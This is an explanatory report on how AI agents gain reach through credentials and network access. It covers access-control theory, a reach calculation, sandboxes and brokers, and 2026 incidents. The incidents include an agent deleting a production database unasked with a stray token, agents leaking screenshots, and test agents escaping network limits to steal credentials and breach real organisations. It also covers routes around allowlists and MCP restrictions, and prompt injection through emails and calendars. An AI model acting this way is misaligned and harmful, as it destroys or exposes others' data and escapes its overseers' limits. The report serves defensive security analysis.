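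Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. Comet's users had let the assistant into their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had refused it access, so the courts had to decide whose permission counted.

On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge found Perplexity probably lacked authorisation, whether or not users had agreed. An older case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, supported this view. Power Ventures gathered people's social-media accounts in one place with their permission. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit,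 the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the company broke the law by continuing after Facebook had told it to stop.

The same appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, which Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon argued that the instructions from Perplexity's servers made the assistant's actions Perplexity's own. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address.

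The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws narrowly, because Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for using an agent.

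The ruling decides only who accessed Amazon's computers, under two hacking laws and on the evidence so far, so it does not establish that a user's consent is enough when a site objects. The facts would be different for an agent that browses from its developer's servers. The court also said little about the position of users. A footnote quoted in McCarthy's post leaves Amazon free to regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept. In the same post, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers themselves.

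Goldman sees a conflict. If websites can turn any objection into a legal barrier, people risk liability for ordinary activities unless they research the terms of every site they visit. But website operators need some legal power to fend off hostile traffic, and Amazon had made its wishes clear. The companies also have commercial reasons for their positions. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes a statement in which Perplexity says Amazon wants to block Comet because agents don't look at its advertising.

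On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

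The case was still undecided at the start of December 2026. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had cut part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

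Amazon has also acted outside the courts. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, an assistant that Meta had just released, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. If Amazon is right that Muse doesn't identify itself, the block shows that a large company can recognise at least some undeclared agents. A small shop may not be able to unless it pays a company such as Cloudflare to do it.

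### Where agents reach further than people

An agent inside a system can also do things that its user could not do in practice, largely because it works faster. Suppose an employee's account can open 100,000 files in a company's Drive. The employee might read twenty of them in a day. An agent using the same account and opening one file per second would get through all of them in about 28 hours, and ten copies working in parallel would need less than three, so the agent could read everything before anyone noticed.

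Speed has mattered in ticket sales for years. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, whose software, as he understands the facts, let brokers buy up scarce concert tickets. Fans could buy tickets through the same website, but not as fast as the brokers' software could.

Automated reading has grown to a similar scale. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, OpenAI's crawler about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web*. These crawlers don't act for individual users, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

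Services can limit how many requests an account may send or how many tickets a customer may buy. These limits rarely affect people but can greatly slow down an agent. They work less well when one user runs agents through several legitimate accounts, because each account has its own limit.

Agents can also use interfaces that few people use. The boat company's bank may let customers download years of transactions as a data file, and its booking program may accept commands that staff have never typed. The owner always had the right to use both but lacked the time or the skill. An agent can read the documentation in a few seconds and try them. In the ServiceNow tests, agents with a terminal sent API requests, which most office staff would never do. Companies often give staff more access than they need, partly because nobody has time to use it all, but an agent working through the same account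 does have the time.

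## Why does reach depend on environments and credentials?

An agent that works through an employee's account can usually open everything the account can, because most systems check the account, not the program using it. Programmers faced the same problem long before language models, when many people and programs began to share one computer. The theory they developed explains why systems work this way and suggests how to determine an agent's reach without counting integrations.

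### The access matrix

Lampson's *Protection* (1971) described access with a table, which security researchers call the access matrix. Each row is a domain, Lampson's word for a context in which a program runs with certain powers. Each column is an object that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists what the domain may do with the object. Part of the table for the boat-hire company might look like this:

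| | Bookings | Pay records | Company email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's account | read, change | read, change | read, send |
| Assistant's account | read, change | none | read, send |
| Public website | read, add | none | none |

An agent's reach ought to be its own row in this table, but an agent that the owner starts on the office computer has no row. Operating systems and online services usually store the table by column, attaching to each object a list of who may use it. Programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep these access control lists up to date with a name for each program. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) observe in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the lists therefore name broad groups, such as user accounts. They knew of no system of this type that treated each running program separately. The owner's agent runs under the owner's account, so it can reach everything in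 the top row, including the pay records, even if the owner only wants help with bookings.

Storing the table by column also makes it hard to look up what one account can reach. The booking system has its own list of users and the email service has another, so someone who wants a complete row has to check every service, including any the company has forgotten. Lampson noted that a system can instead store the table by row, by giving each domain a list of the objects it may use. Programmers call each entry a capability. The tokens, keys and cookies on a laptop are a rough version of a row, because each one gives whoever holds it access to particular systems. An agent's row is therefore much closer to a list of the credentials it can use than to a list of its integrations.

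### Ambient authority

Programs often use access without explicitly requesting it. On Unix and similar systems, a program gives only a file's name to read it. The operating system checks which account the program is running under and opens the file if that account may read it. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, and compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open for the right people. Similarly, a logged-in browser attaches the right cookie to each request, so the agent doesn't have to choose one.

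As a result, programs can usually do far more than they need to. Miller and Shapiro use the card game Solitaire as an example in *Paradigm Regained*. The game only needs to draw in its own window, respond to clicks and perhaps save a file. But it runs with all the player's access, so it could search the player's email and sell what it finds without breaking any of the operating system's rules.

Two Unix commands that copy a file need different amounts of access. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program `cp` receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files first and passes them to `cat`, which could do its job with no other access.

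Most agents are more like `cp`. An agent asked to correct "the budget" has to search the user's files to find it. A harness could ask the user to pick the file and give the agent access only to that file. This would be safer, but the user would have to do part of the work, and for many tasks nobody knows in advance which files will matter. People find agents useful because they can find the right files themselves, so agents tend to get broad access.

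### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a story, which it calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics on its use, so Tymshare gave it permission to save them in a directory that also contained the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

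According to Hardy, the compiler went wrong because it had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a function that let programs switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the notes. A customer who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply, so the trick would fail.

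An agent that reads a stranger's email while logged in as the owner has the owner's access, and the email may contain instructions from someone other than the owner. Anthropic concedes that an agent cannot reliably tell a tool's legitimate output from instructions hidden in it.

Capabilities help less with this problem than they would have at Tymshare, where the compiler used the wrong source of access for a file. A hijacked agent may use the right access to carry out a request from the wrong person. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the agent to email the customer list to a stranger. If the agent properly holds capabilities for both the list and the mailbox, the access rules won't stop it. A deployer can prevent this theft by giving the agent only one of the two, but then the agent can't do any legitimate task that needs both.

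### Permission and authority

An agent can also affect systems that are missing from its row. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which is every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. Karp (2026) gives the example of a service that updates a database on request. A person who may use the service has the authority to update the database, even without permission to open it.

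The same distinction applies to the agent in Anthropic's March 2026 example, which passes on a message through a calendar invitation. The agent has permission to edit the calendar but not to send email. It still has the authority to message anyone the user can invite, because it can write in the description of a one-on-one meeting. Someone who checked its list of tools for a way to contact people would probably miss this.

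In another of Anthropic's examples, a company bars an agent from its human resources system. The agent works out employees' salaries anyway by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters that it finds in shared storage. It has permission to read every document it uses.

Anthropic argues that American security standards have no category for such cases. The usual definition of a security incident requires someone to act "without lawful authority", but the agent used calendar access that the user had granted. A company that looks only for break-ins and stolen passwords would therefore find nothing wrong.

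Security researchers have modelled this kind of indirect route for decades. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* represents a system as a graph in which the points are users, programs and files, and the arrows show which rights one has over another. Some rules describe how rights can spread, and a separate set describes how information can spread when rights don't. Under a rule called "post", if one party can write to an object and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second. The meeting description in Anthropic's example is such an object. The colleague who reads it learns something but gains no new rights, so a record of who has which rights would not change.

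### Affordances

Research on AI auditing has a similar concept called available affordances. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, define these as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that a system has, and distinguish them from what it is able and inclined to do. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* explains that affordances determine which capabilities a system has the opportunity to use in its current situation.

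A model may be able to write a web request that deletes a cloud database. It has that capability wherever it runs, but the request will work only if the environment has a network connection and a suitable key. Reach covers the affordances that consist of access to other systems. Affordances also seem to include other opportunities to affect the world, such as having a user who follows the agent's advice.

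Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances. This is practical when a developer makes a single decision about whether to connect a chatbot to the internet. But the affordances of an agent on a laptop change whenever the user signs in to a new service, and no company will hold an audit each time. Assessing these changes would require a calculation that software can repeat.

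### Calculating reach

The calculation starts with the places the agent can already use, such as the laptop where its shell runs. It then adds every system the agent can contact from those places, if the system is open to anyone or accepts a credential the agent has found so far. Each new system may contain more credentials or be able to contact systems that the laptop can't, so the calculation repeats with the larger set until a pass adds nothing, and mathematicians call the resulting set a closure.

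R₀ = the places the agent can use at the start

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ, plus every system that some place in Rₙ can contact and that is open or accepts a credential found in Rₙ

reach = Rₙ, once Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ

The process always ends, because the number of systems is finite and every pass except the last adds at least one to the set. The order in which the agent explores doesn't affect the result, because systems never leave the set, so one that qualifies on an early pass would still qualify on a later one.

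The same reasoning appears in older work on security. Miller and Shapiro sum up a rule of their model as "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that a program can gain new access only through access it already has. An agent therefore can't reach the payroll if no chain of connections leads there. *Access Control Systems*, a textbook, likewise describes the spread of information in the take-grant model as a generalisation of transitive closure, which is the set of all points reachable by following arrows in a graph.

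A measure of an agent's reach is more informative if it counts open systems separately, because an agent with an ordinary internet connection can read so many public web pages that they would swamp everything else in the total. A bank that asks for a fingerprint before each payment doesn't accept the agent's credentials for payments, although an open session may still let the agent read the balance. The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't guess passwords or exploit software faults. Both are possible on the internet, although Miller and Shapiro's model rules them out.

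### Two invented agents

The following example is invented. It leaves out public websites and counts only the laptop and systems that require a credential.

Agent A is a chat assistant with twelve integrations, each connected to one system. It has no shell and no other network access. Suppose a document in one of the twelve systems contains a database password. The agent can read the password but has no tool that can contact the database, so its reach is still twelve systems.

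Agent B has no integrations, but it has a shell on a developer's laptop. The credentials saved on the laptop give it access to 40 code repositories, 28 cloud resources (such as databases and storage folders) and 4 servers. One of the repositories contains a password for a customer database, and one of the servers contains a key for a payment service.

| Pass | What the calculation adds | Total |
|---|---|---|
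| Start | The laptop | 1 |
| First | 40 repositories, 28 cloud resources and 4 servers | 73 |
| Second | The customer database and the payment service | 75 |
| Third | Nothing | 75 |

Agent A has 12 integrations and Agent B has none, but Agent B's reach is more than six times as large. This example shows only that counting integrations and measuring reach can rank two agents in opposite orders. It would be just as easy to invent the opposite case, with a chat assistant that has hundreds of integrations and a developer whose laptop is almost empty. Which case is more common depends on the credentials people keep on their machines.

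The calculation also shows which changes would reduce Agent B's reach most.

| Change | Agent B's reach |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| Limit the cloud key to one resource | 48 |
| Allow connections only to the site that hosts the repositories | 41 |
| Remove the credential for the repositories | 34 |
| Cut the network | 1 |

Limiting the cloud key removes 27 systems from the agent's reach. If those systems had held both the password and the payment key, the agent would also have lost the customer database and the payment service, leaving it with 46 systems. Removing the repository credential takes away 41 systems, including the customer database, because the agent can no longer find the database password. This assumes the laptop has no copy of the repository. The importance of a credential depends partly on what else the agent can find in the systems that credential opens.

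Narrower rights can make an agent safer without changing this total. If the developer replaces the repository credential with a read-only one, Agent B can still read all 75 systems but can change only 35. Separate totals for reading and changing would show the difference.

### Sandboxes, network allowlists and credential brokers

The companies and people who deploy agents can limit each part of the calculation. A sandbox changes where the agent starts and which credentials it finds there. Suppose the developer moves Agent B into a sandbox with a copy of one repository and none of the laptop's saved credentials. If the network is open and the copy happens to contain the password for the customer database, the agent's reach falls to 2, the sandbox and the database. A folder shared between the sandbox and the laptop can extend that reach much further if it contains the laptop's keys.

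A network allowlist specifies the only addresses an agent may contact. It works even if the agent has found credentials for other systems. In the table, for example, the agent still has the cloud key but can't use it. However, an allowlist usually specifies addresses, not accounts, and the site that hosts the company's repositories probably hosts other people's too. A hidden instruction could include a token for an attacker's repository on the same site, and the agent could then copy the company's code into that repository. This would raise the agent's reach only from 41 to 42, but the attacker's repository would matter more than most of the others.

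An allowed system may also pass requests on to systems that aren't on the list. For example, if the list includes a service that fetches any web page on request, the agent can use it to read the rest of the web, including sites it isn't permitted to contact directly.

A credential broker is a program outside the agent's environment that holds credentials for the agent. The agent sends a request without a key, and the broker checks the request, adds the key and forwards it. Some harnesses already do this for MCP servers, the arrangement Varda defended in the argument over command lines.

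A broker that forwards every request doesn't reduce the agent's reach. The agent loses its direct permission to use the 40 repositories but keeps the same authority over them through the broker. However, it can no longer copy the key and give it to someone else, and the deployer can cut off access at any time. Miller and colleagues describe a mechanism of this kind from 1974. Alice wants Bob to be able to use Carol temporarily, so she gives him access to a forwarder that passes his messages to Carol. When Alice switches the forwarder off, Bob loses access, and so does anyone he shared it with.

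The broker reduces an agent's reach only if it refuses some requests, for example by forwarding only those that concern the repository the agent is working on. The broker can also become a confused deputy itself. Suppose one broker serves both the owner's agent and the assistant's agent at the boat company, and chooses a key based only on which system the request is for. The assistant's agent could then get the pay records with the owner's key. To prevent this, the broker has to use the credentials of the person whose agent made the request.

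All three methods work only if the agent can't alter them. An allowlist in a settings file won't stop an agent that can edit the file and decides to do so. Instructing the model to stay out of the pay records may make the agent less likely to open them, but the agent can still open them.

### Limits that change with the task

Fixed limits suit programs with a fixed purpose, but a general-purpose agent may need to send money today and not tomorrow. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week with one who asks for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule that allows payments leaves the second user open to theft, while one that forbids them prevents the refund.

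The Sapien system writes a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes rules for which tools the agent may call, in what order and with what inputs. This model isn't given emails or web pages, so an attacker can't hide instructions in its input. Software then checks each call against the rules. In the refund example, the agent must first list the recent transactions, and may then pay only a recipient and an amount that appear in that list. A policy that only listed the allowed tools would let the agent send any amount to anyone.

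Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Toolathlon. With all four models, agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them. The researchers then assumed an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether each policy would have allowed any sequence of calls that carried out the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, whose tasks are longer. Lists of allowed tools ruled out about half as many attacks on Toolathlon as the policies did.

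This test is demanding because a policy failed if it left open even one way to carry out the attack. But the method depends on the tools behaving as described and on every call passing through the check. A vague request also produces a loose policy. The method probably suits narrow tools better than a shell, because one shell command can start a long script, and the software would have to work out everything the script might do.

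Under such a policy, an agent's reach depends on its current task as well as its environment. The agent that summarises the inbox has the same credentials as the one that sends the refund, but it can't use them to pay anyone.

### Why there is no general test

A company might want a guarantee that an agent will never gain the right to read the pay records, whatever it or anyone else does later. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no method can decide for every system whether such a guarantee holds.

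Harrison and colleagues started from an access matrix and added commands that change it. A command first checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it can add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. A right "leaks" if some command can put it in a cell that didn't already contain it. They asked whether an algorithm could take any set of commands and any starting matrix and determine whether a given right could ever leak.

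To show that none could, they designed commands that imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. The machine works on a long tape divided into squares, each holding a symbol. In the imitation, each square becomes a row of the access matrix, and rights in the matrix record the symbols. Each command changes the rights as the machine would change its tape, and one particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach that state, so no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary right will leak.

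This result rules out a single method that works for every system, but particular systems may still be easy to analyse. Miller and Shapiro point out that people often misread it as showing that the question can never be answered. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, although they considered such systems too limited to be realistic. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in its proof of how hard these simple systems are to analyse. An algorithm also exists for systems in which no command can create new rows or columns, but it may take far too long to be useful.

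The take-grant model is much easier to analyze. It has a small, fixed set of rules for passing on rights, and Bishop notes that an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the graph whether a right can spread. This holds even though users can create any number of new objects.

The closure is also easy to calculate because it assumes a fixed list of systems and credentials that the agent can't add to. Real agents can sometimes create new ones. For example, Agent B could use its cloud key to start a machine inside the company's private network, and that machine might be able to contact systems that the laptop can't. A cautious analyst would treat everything the key could create as if it already existed, which keeps the calculation simple but may overstate the agent's reach.

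Miller and Shapiro write that such a conservative bound gives "a reliable 'no' or 'maybe'". If a cautious calculation leaves out the pay records, the agent can't reach them by the routes the calculation covers, but if it includes them, the agent may or may not be able to reach them. The "no" is reliable only if the list of systems and credentials is complete, because omitting even one key can make it wrong.

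### What the closure leaves out

The closure follows credentials, so it misses effects that an agent causes through other programs. Suppose a build server automatically runs the code in one of Agent B's 40 repositories, then uses its own key to update the company's website. Agent B has no credential for the server or the website, but it can affect both by changing the code. Counting them would raise the total from 75 to 77.

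An analyst could include such cases by adding every system that acts on data the agent can change. This rule would include nearly everything if applied without limit, because almost every system eventually uses data from some other system. To avoid this, Miller and Shapiro consider how the programs in between behave. If the build server publishes only code that a second person has approved, the agent can't change the website alone, and the analyst can leave the website out. This gives a more accurate total, but someone has to understand each program and trust it to behave as expected. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority that distinguish bounds based on connections alone from bounds that take behaviour into account.

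The total also counts every system equally. An abandoned test repository and the payment service each add one to Agent B's reach, although the company would care far more about losing control of the payment service. Most companies would rather have an agent that can reach 75 old test projects than one that can reach 12 systems including payroll.

Like any measure of reach, the calculation also doesn't account for skill or intent. Agent B's reach is 75 even if the model never opens another system or is too weak to find the password in the repository. A stronger model on the same laptop has the same calculated reach but is likely to find and use more of it.

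## What gave agents their reach in recorded incidents?

In most of the well-documented incidents from 2026, the agent used no dedicated integration with the system it affected. It had a working network connection and usually a credential that somebody had created for another purpose or left where the agent could find it. These cases suggest that an agent's reach depends on what it can contact and which credentials it can find. Four questions help explain that reach in each incident: did the agent use a dedicated integration, what network access did it have, whose credential did it use, and who had granted that credential?

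### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that held its customers' data, with one request in nine seconds. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

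The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, which hosts the service. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single web request to Railway's API with the token attached. The API deleted the volume, which held the production data, without asking for confirmation.

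PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line program. Crane did not know that it could also delete storage, and writes that he would never have stored it if he had. The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the records of their bookings no longer existed. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

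Written rules didn't prevent any of this. PocketOS had put safety rules in the project's settings, and Cursor's instructions, as the agent later quoted them, forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's later explanation of its action is weak evidence of the cause.

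A few days later, Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called the API directly. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited, so each one gives full control. But Abdelwahab lists three types of token, which cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project and, if necessary, a single environment within it. OAuth is a fourth option, meant for outside applications. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Railway accepts some of the blame for this because its process for creating tokens didn't make clear which type to choose.

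Both accounts may be partly right. The three token sizes limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that limits what it can do there, for example by letting it change domains but not delete storage. Only OAuth comes with permissions that detailed. A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented the loss. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, even a narrower token might have been able to delete the live database.

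The agent also took a route with fewer safeguards than the one a person would normally use. Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, while a deletion through the API was immediate. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

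Railway has an MCP server, but the agent didn't use it. Abdelwahab recommends the server because users sign in through a browser, choose which projects the agent may manage and leave no token on the disk. The server's limits apply only to agents that go through it, so the post overstates the protection when it says the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. If PocketOS had installed the server, its agent would still have had a shell, a connection to Railway and a token in a file.

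Crane wants services to destroy data only after a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone. He suggests making the user type the volume's name, which an agent could easily do. He also suggests approval by text message, which would work much better as long as the agent can't read the user's texts.

Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. The backups still existed, but the deletion had made them appear unavailable on the website. Railway changed the API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

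Some retellings are wrong about details that affect the four questions. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls the key a "root API token", but Railway has no separate root key, and the token was an ordinary one with the widest scope. Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to the production environment, where it deleted code. In Crane's account, the agent was working in staging, reached production on its own and deleted data. Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover several months of data, but that was before Railway recovered the data.

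The second of these errors is the most misleading for anyone trying to prevent a repeat. PocketOS hadn't assigned an agent to production, so avoiding such assignments doesn't make a company safe. A first calculation of the agent's reach would have included the whole Railway account, because the token was on the agent's machine.

### Credentials lying in project files

Coding projects often contain credentials that a given task doesn't need. TechRadar's *«Jeg har lekket hemmeligheter»*, published in November 2026, describes an engineer who asked a coding assistant to review some changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a file containing a GitLab token. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the personnel system and a login for a business-intelligence service. The assistant opened the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time sent its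 contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked in a copy of the project without the file, it read all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords.

The report doesn't claim that the assistant used the extra credentials. But the assistant's reach grew each time it opened the file, because it could have used any of them that worked from its machine. The security company NordLayer found the case with a monitoring product, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such findings. It doesn't name the employer.

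Agents also help put credentials in these files. When Claude Code asks to run a command and the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password, in a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, another security company, found copies of this file in 103,617 public GitHub repositories. About 2% of those repositories exposed a total of 2,539 secrets, including the owner's password for a database of medical records. Another company's agent with open internet access could find and use such a password.

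### Screenshots on public GitHub pages

In a larger set of leaks, the agents used accounts they needed for their work. Developers often ask a coding agent to fix part of an application's interface and to show reviewers a screenshot of the result. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through its website, but coding agents usually work from a command line. So some agents put the images in public repositories, where anyone could see them.

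Researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations that AI coding agents had posted to public GitHub repositories (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, 2026). In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to a billing screen created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records there. The security team didn't notice because the agent ran on the developer's laptop and published outside the company's own GitHub organisation.

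A developer's GitHub login can normally create a public repository as well as upload code, so the agents didn't need to find a stray token. They had no way to attach an image from the command line. A person would have used the website and kept the image in the private repository. An integration that could do the same might have prevented many of the leaks.

Other leaks went through a purpose-built tool. At about a third of the organisations, developers were running gitshot, an open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the developer's agent had found gitshot on its own. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill, which led them all to use their existing access in the same harmful way. Within a week, they had uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features that were weeks or months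 from release.

### Tests with a way onto the internet

OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported that agents broke into real organisations while being tested on their hacking skills. Both companies ran the tests with fewer safeguards than their public products have, and neither gave its agents an integration with the organisations they attacked.

OpenAI's test environments had no direct internet access in July 2026, but agents could install software through a package service that OpenAI ran. That service was connected to the internet, and the agents made it pass on their requests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that one agent then found 14 publicly exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. These credentials gave both read and write access. The agents later took more credentials from inside Hugging Face's systems. The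 Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that they also used exposed credentials for four accounts, two of them read-only, on four other services.

No person directed the attack or gave the agents these credentials. The agents got online through the weakness of network allowlists described earlier. Their access then grew much as it does in the repeated passes of the reach calculation, with each system supplying credentials for the next. But the agents also exploited previously unknown software faults, which the calculation leaves out, so even a complete list of credentials and connections would have underestimated how far they could get.

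Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three separate tests in which Claude was supposed to break into fictional companies but broke into real organisations instead. Claude didn't have to break out of the test environments to reach them. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the environments.

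The credentials in these cases came mostly from the victims' own systems. In one test, the agent also opened its own accounts with an email service and the package registry PyPI. It failed to get a phone number it needed to register an email address, then found a free provider that would accept it. A phone check at one service therefore may not stop an agent from registering at another. The harmful package that the agent published ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

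The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while a newer research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, even though it could still reach the target. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from this difference, because the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

Less is known about how an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June 2026. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public medical spending when it bypassed restrictions and accessed files. OpenAI said its models had been looking up answers and "took actions we did not intend", and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agent evidently had an internet connection, but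 neither side's published statement mentions a credential, so it may not have needed one.

### When the integration was the path

Integrations have leaked data too. In June 2025, the software company Asana told customers that a fault in its new MCP server could have shown one organisation's information to users at another. Asana took the server offline to fix it. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark was secretly sending its developer a copy of every email. Earlier versions had worked normally, so a user who checked one of them when installing it would have found nothing wrong.

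The four questions have quite different answers here. The users had deliberately connected the integration and given it a credential for its intended purpose. An agent could do exactly what its user asked, such as sending a customer an invoice, and the data would still leak. Limiting what the agent could do elsewhere on the user's computer wouldn't have helped. These cases are the best argument for counting integrations, because each server a company installs is one more program that handles its data and may be faulty or malicious. But a public register doesn't show how many servers a company has installed, which is the relevant number.

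An agent can sometimes reach more without an integration than with one. In the second case described by TechRadar, also from NordLayer, an employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, where the company kept its internal documents. The company's MCP connection appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The employee may have only wanted an easier way to work, but the token bypassed a restriction on the company's official connection. Anyone who checked only that connection would have concluded that the agent couldn't read the pages.

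### Access routes compared

| Case | Dedicated integration | Network access | Credential | Who granted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Not used | Could contact Railway | Account-wide token | PocketOS, for managing domains |
| GitHub screenshots | A purpose-built tool in use at about a third of organisations | Could contact GitHub | Mostly employees' own accounts | Employees, for coding |
| Hugging Face | Not used | Only a package service, which led to the internet | Publicly exposed, then stolen | Nobody |
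| Anthropic's tests | Not used | Open by mistake | Taken from victims, or from accounts the agent opened | Nobody |
| Medicare portal | None reported | Open internet | None reported | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Confluence | Blocked the pages | Could contact Confluence | API token | The employee |
| Asana | Used | Through the MCP server | User's sign-in | The user, for this purpose |
| Postmark | Used | Through the MCP server | User's Postmark key | The user, for this purpose |

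Removing every integration would have prevented the Asana and Postmark leaks and perhaps some of the screenshots, but would have made no difference at PocketOS, Hugging Face or the organisations in Anthropic's tests.

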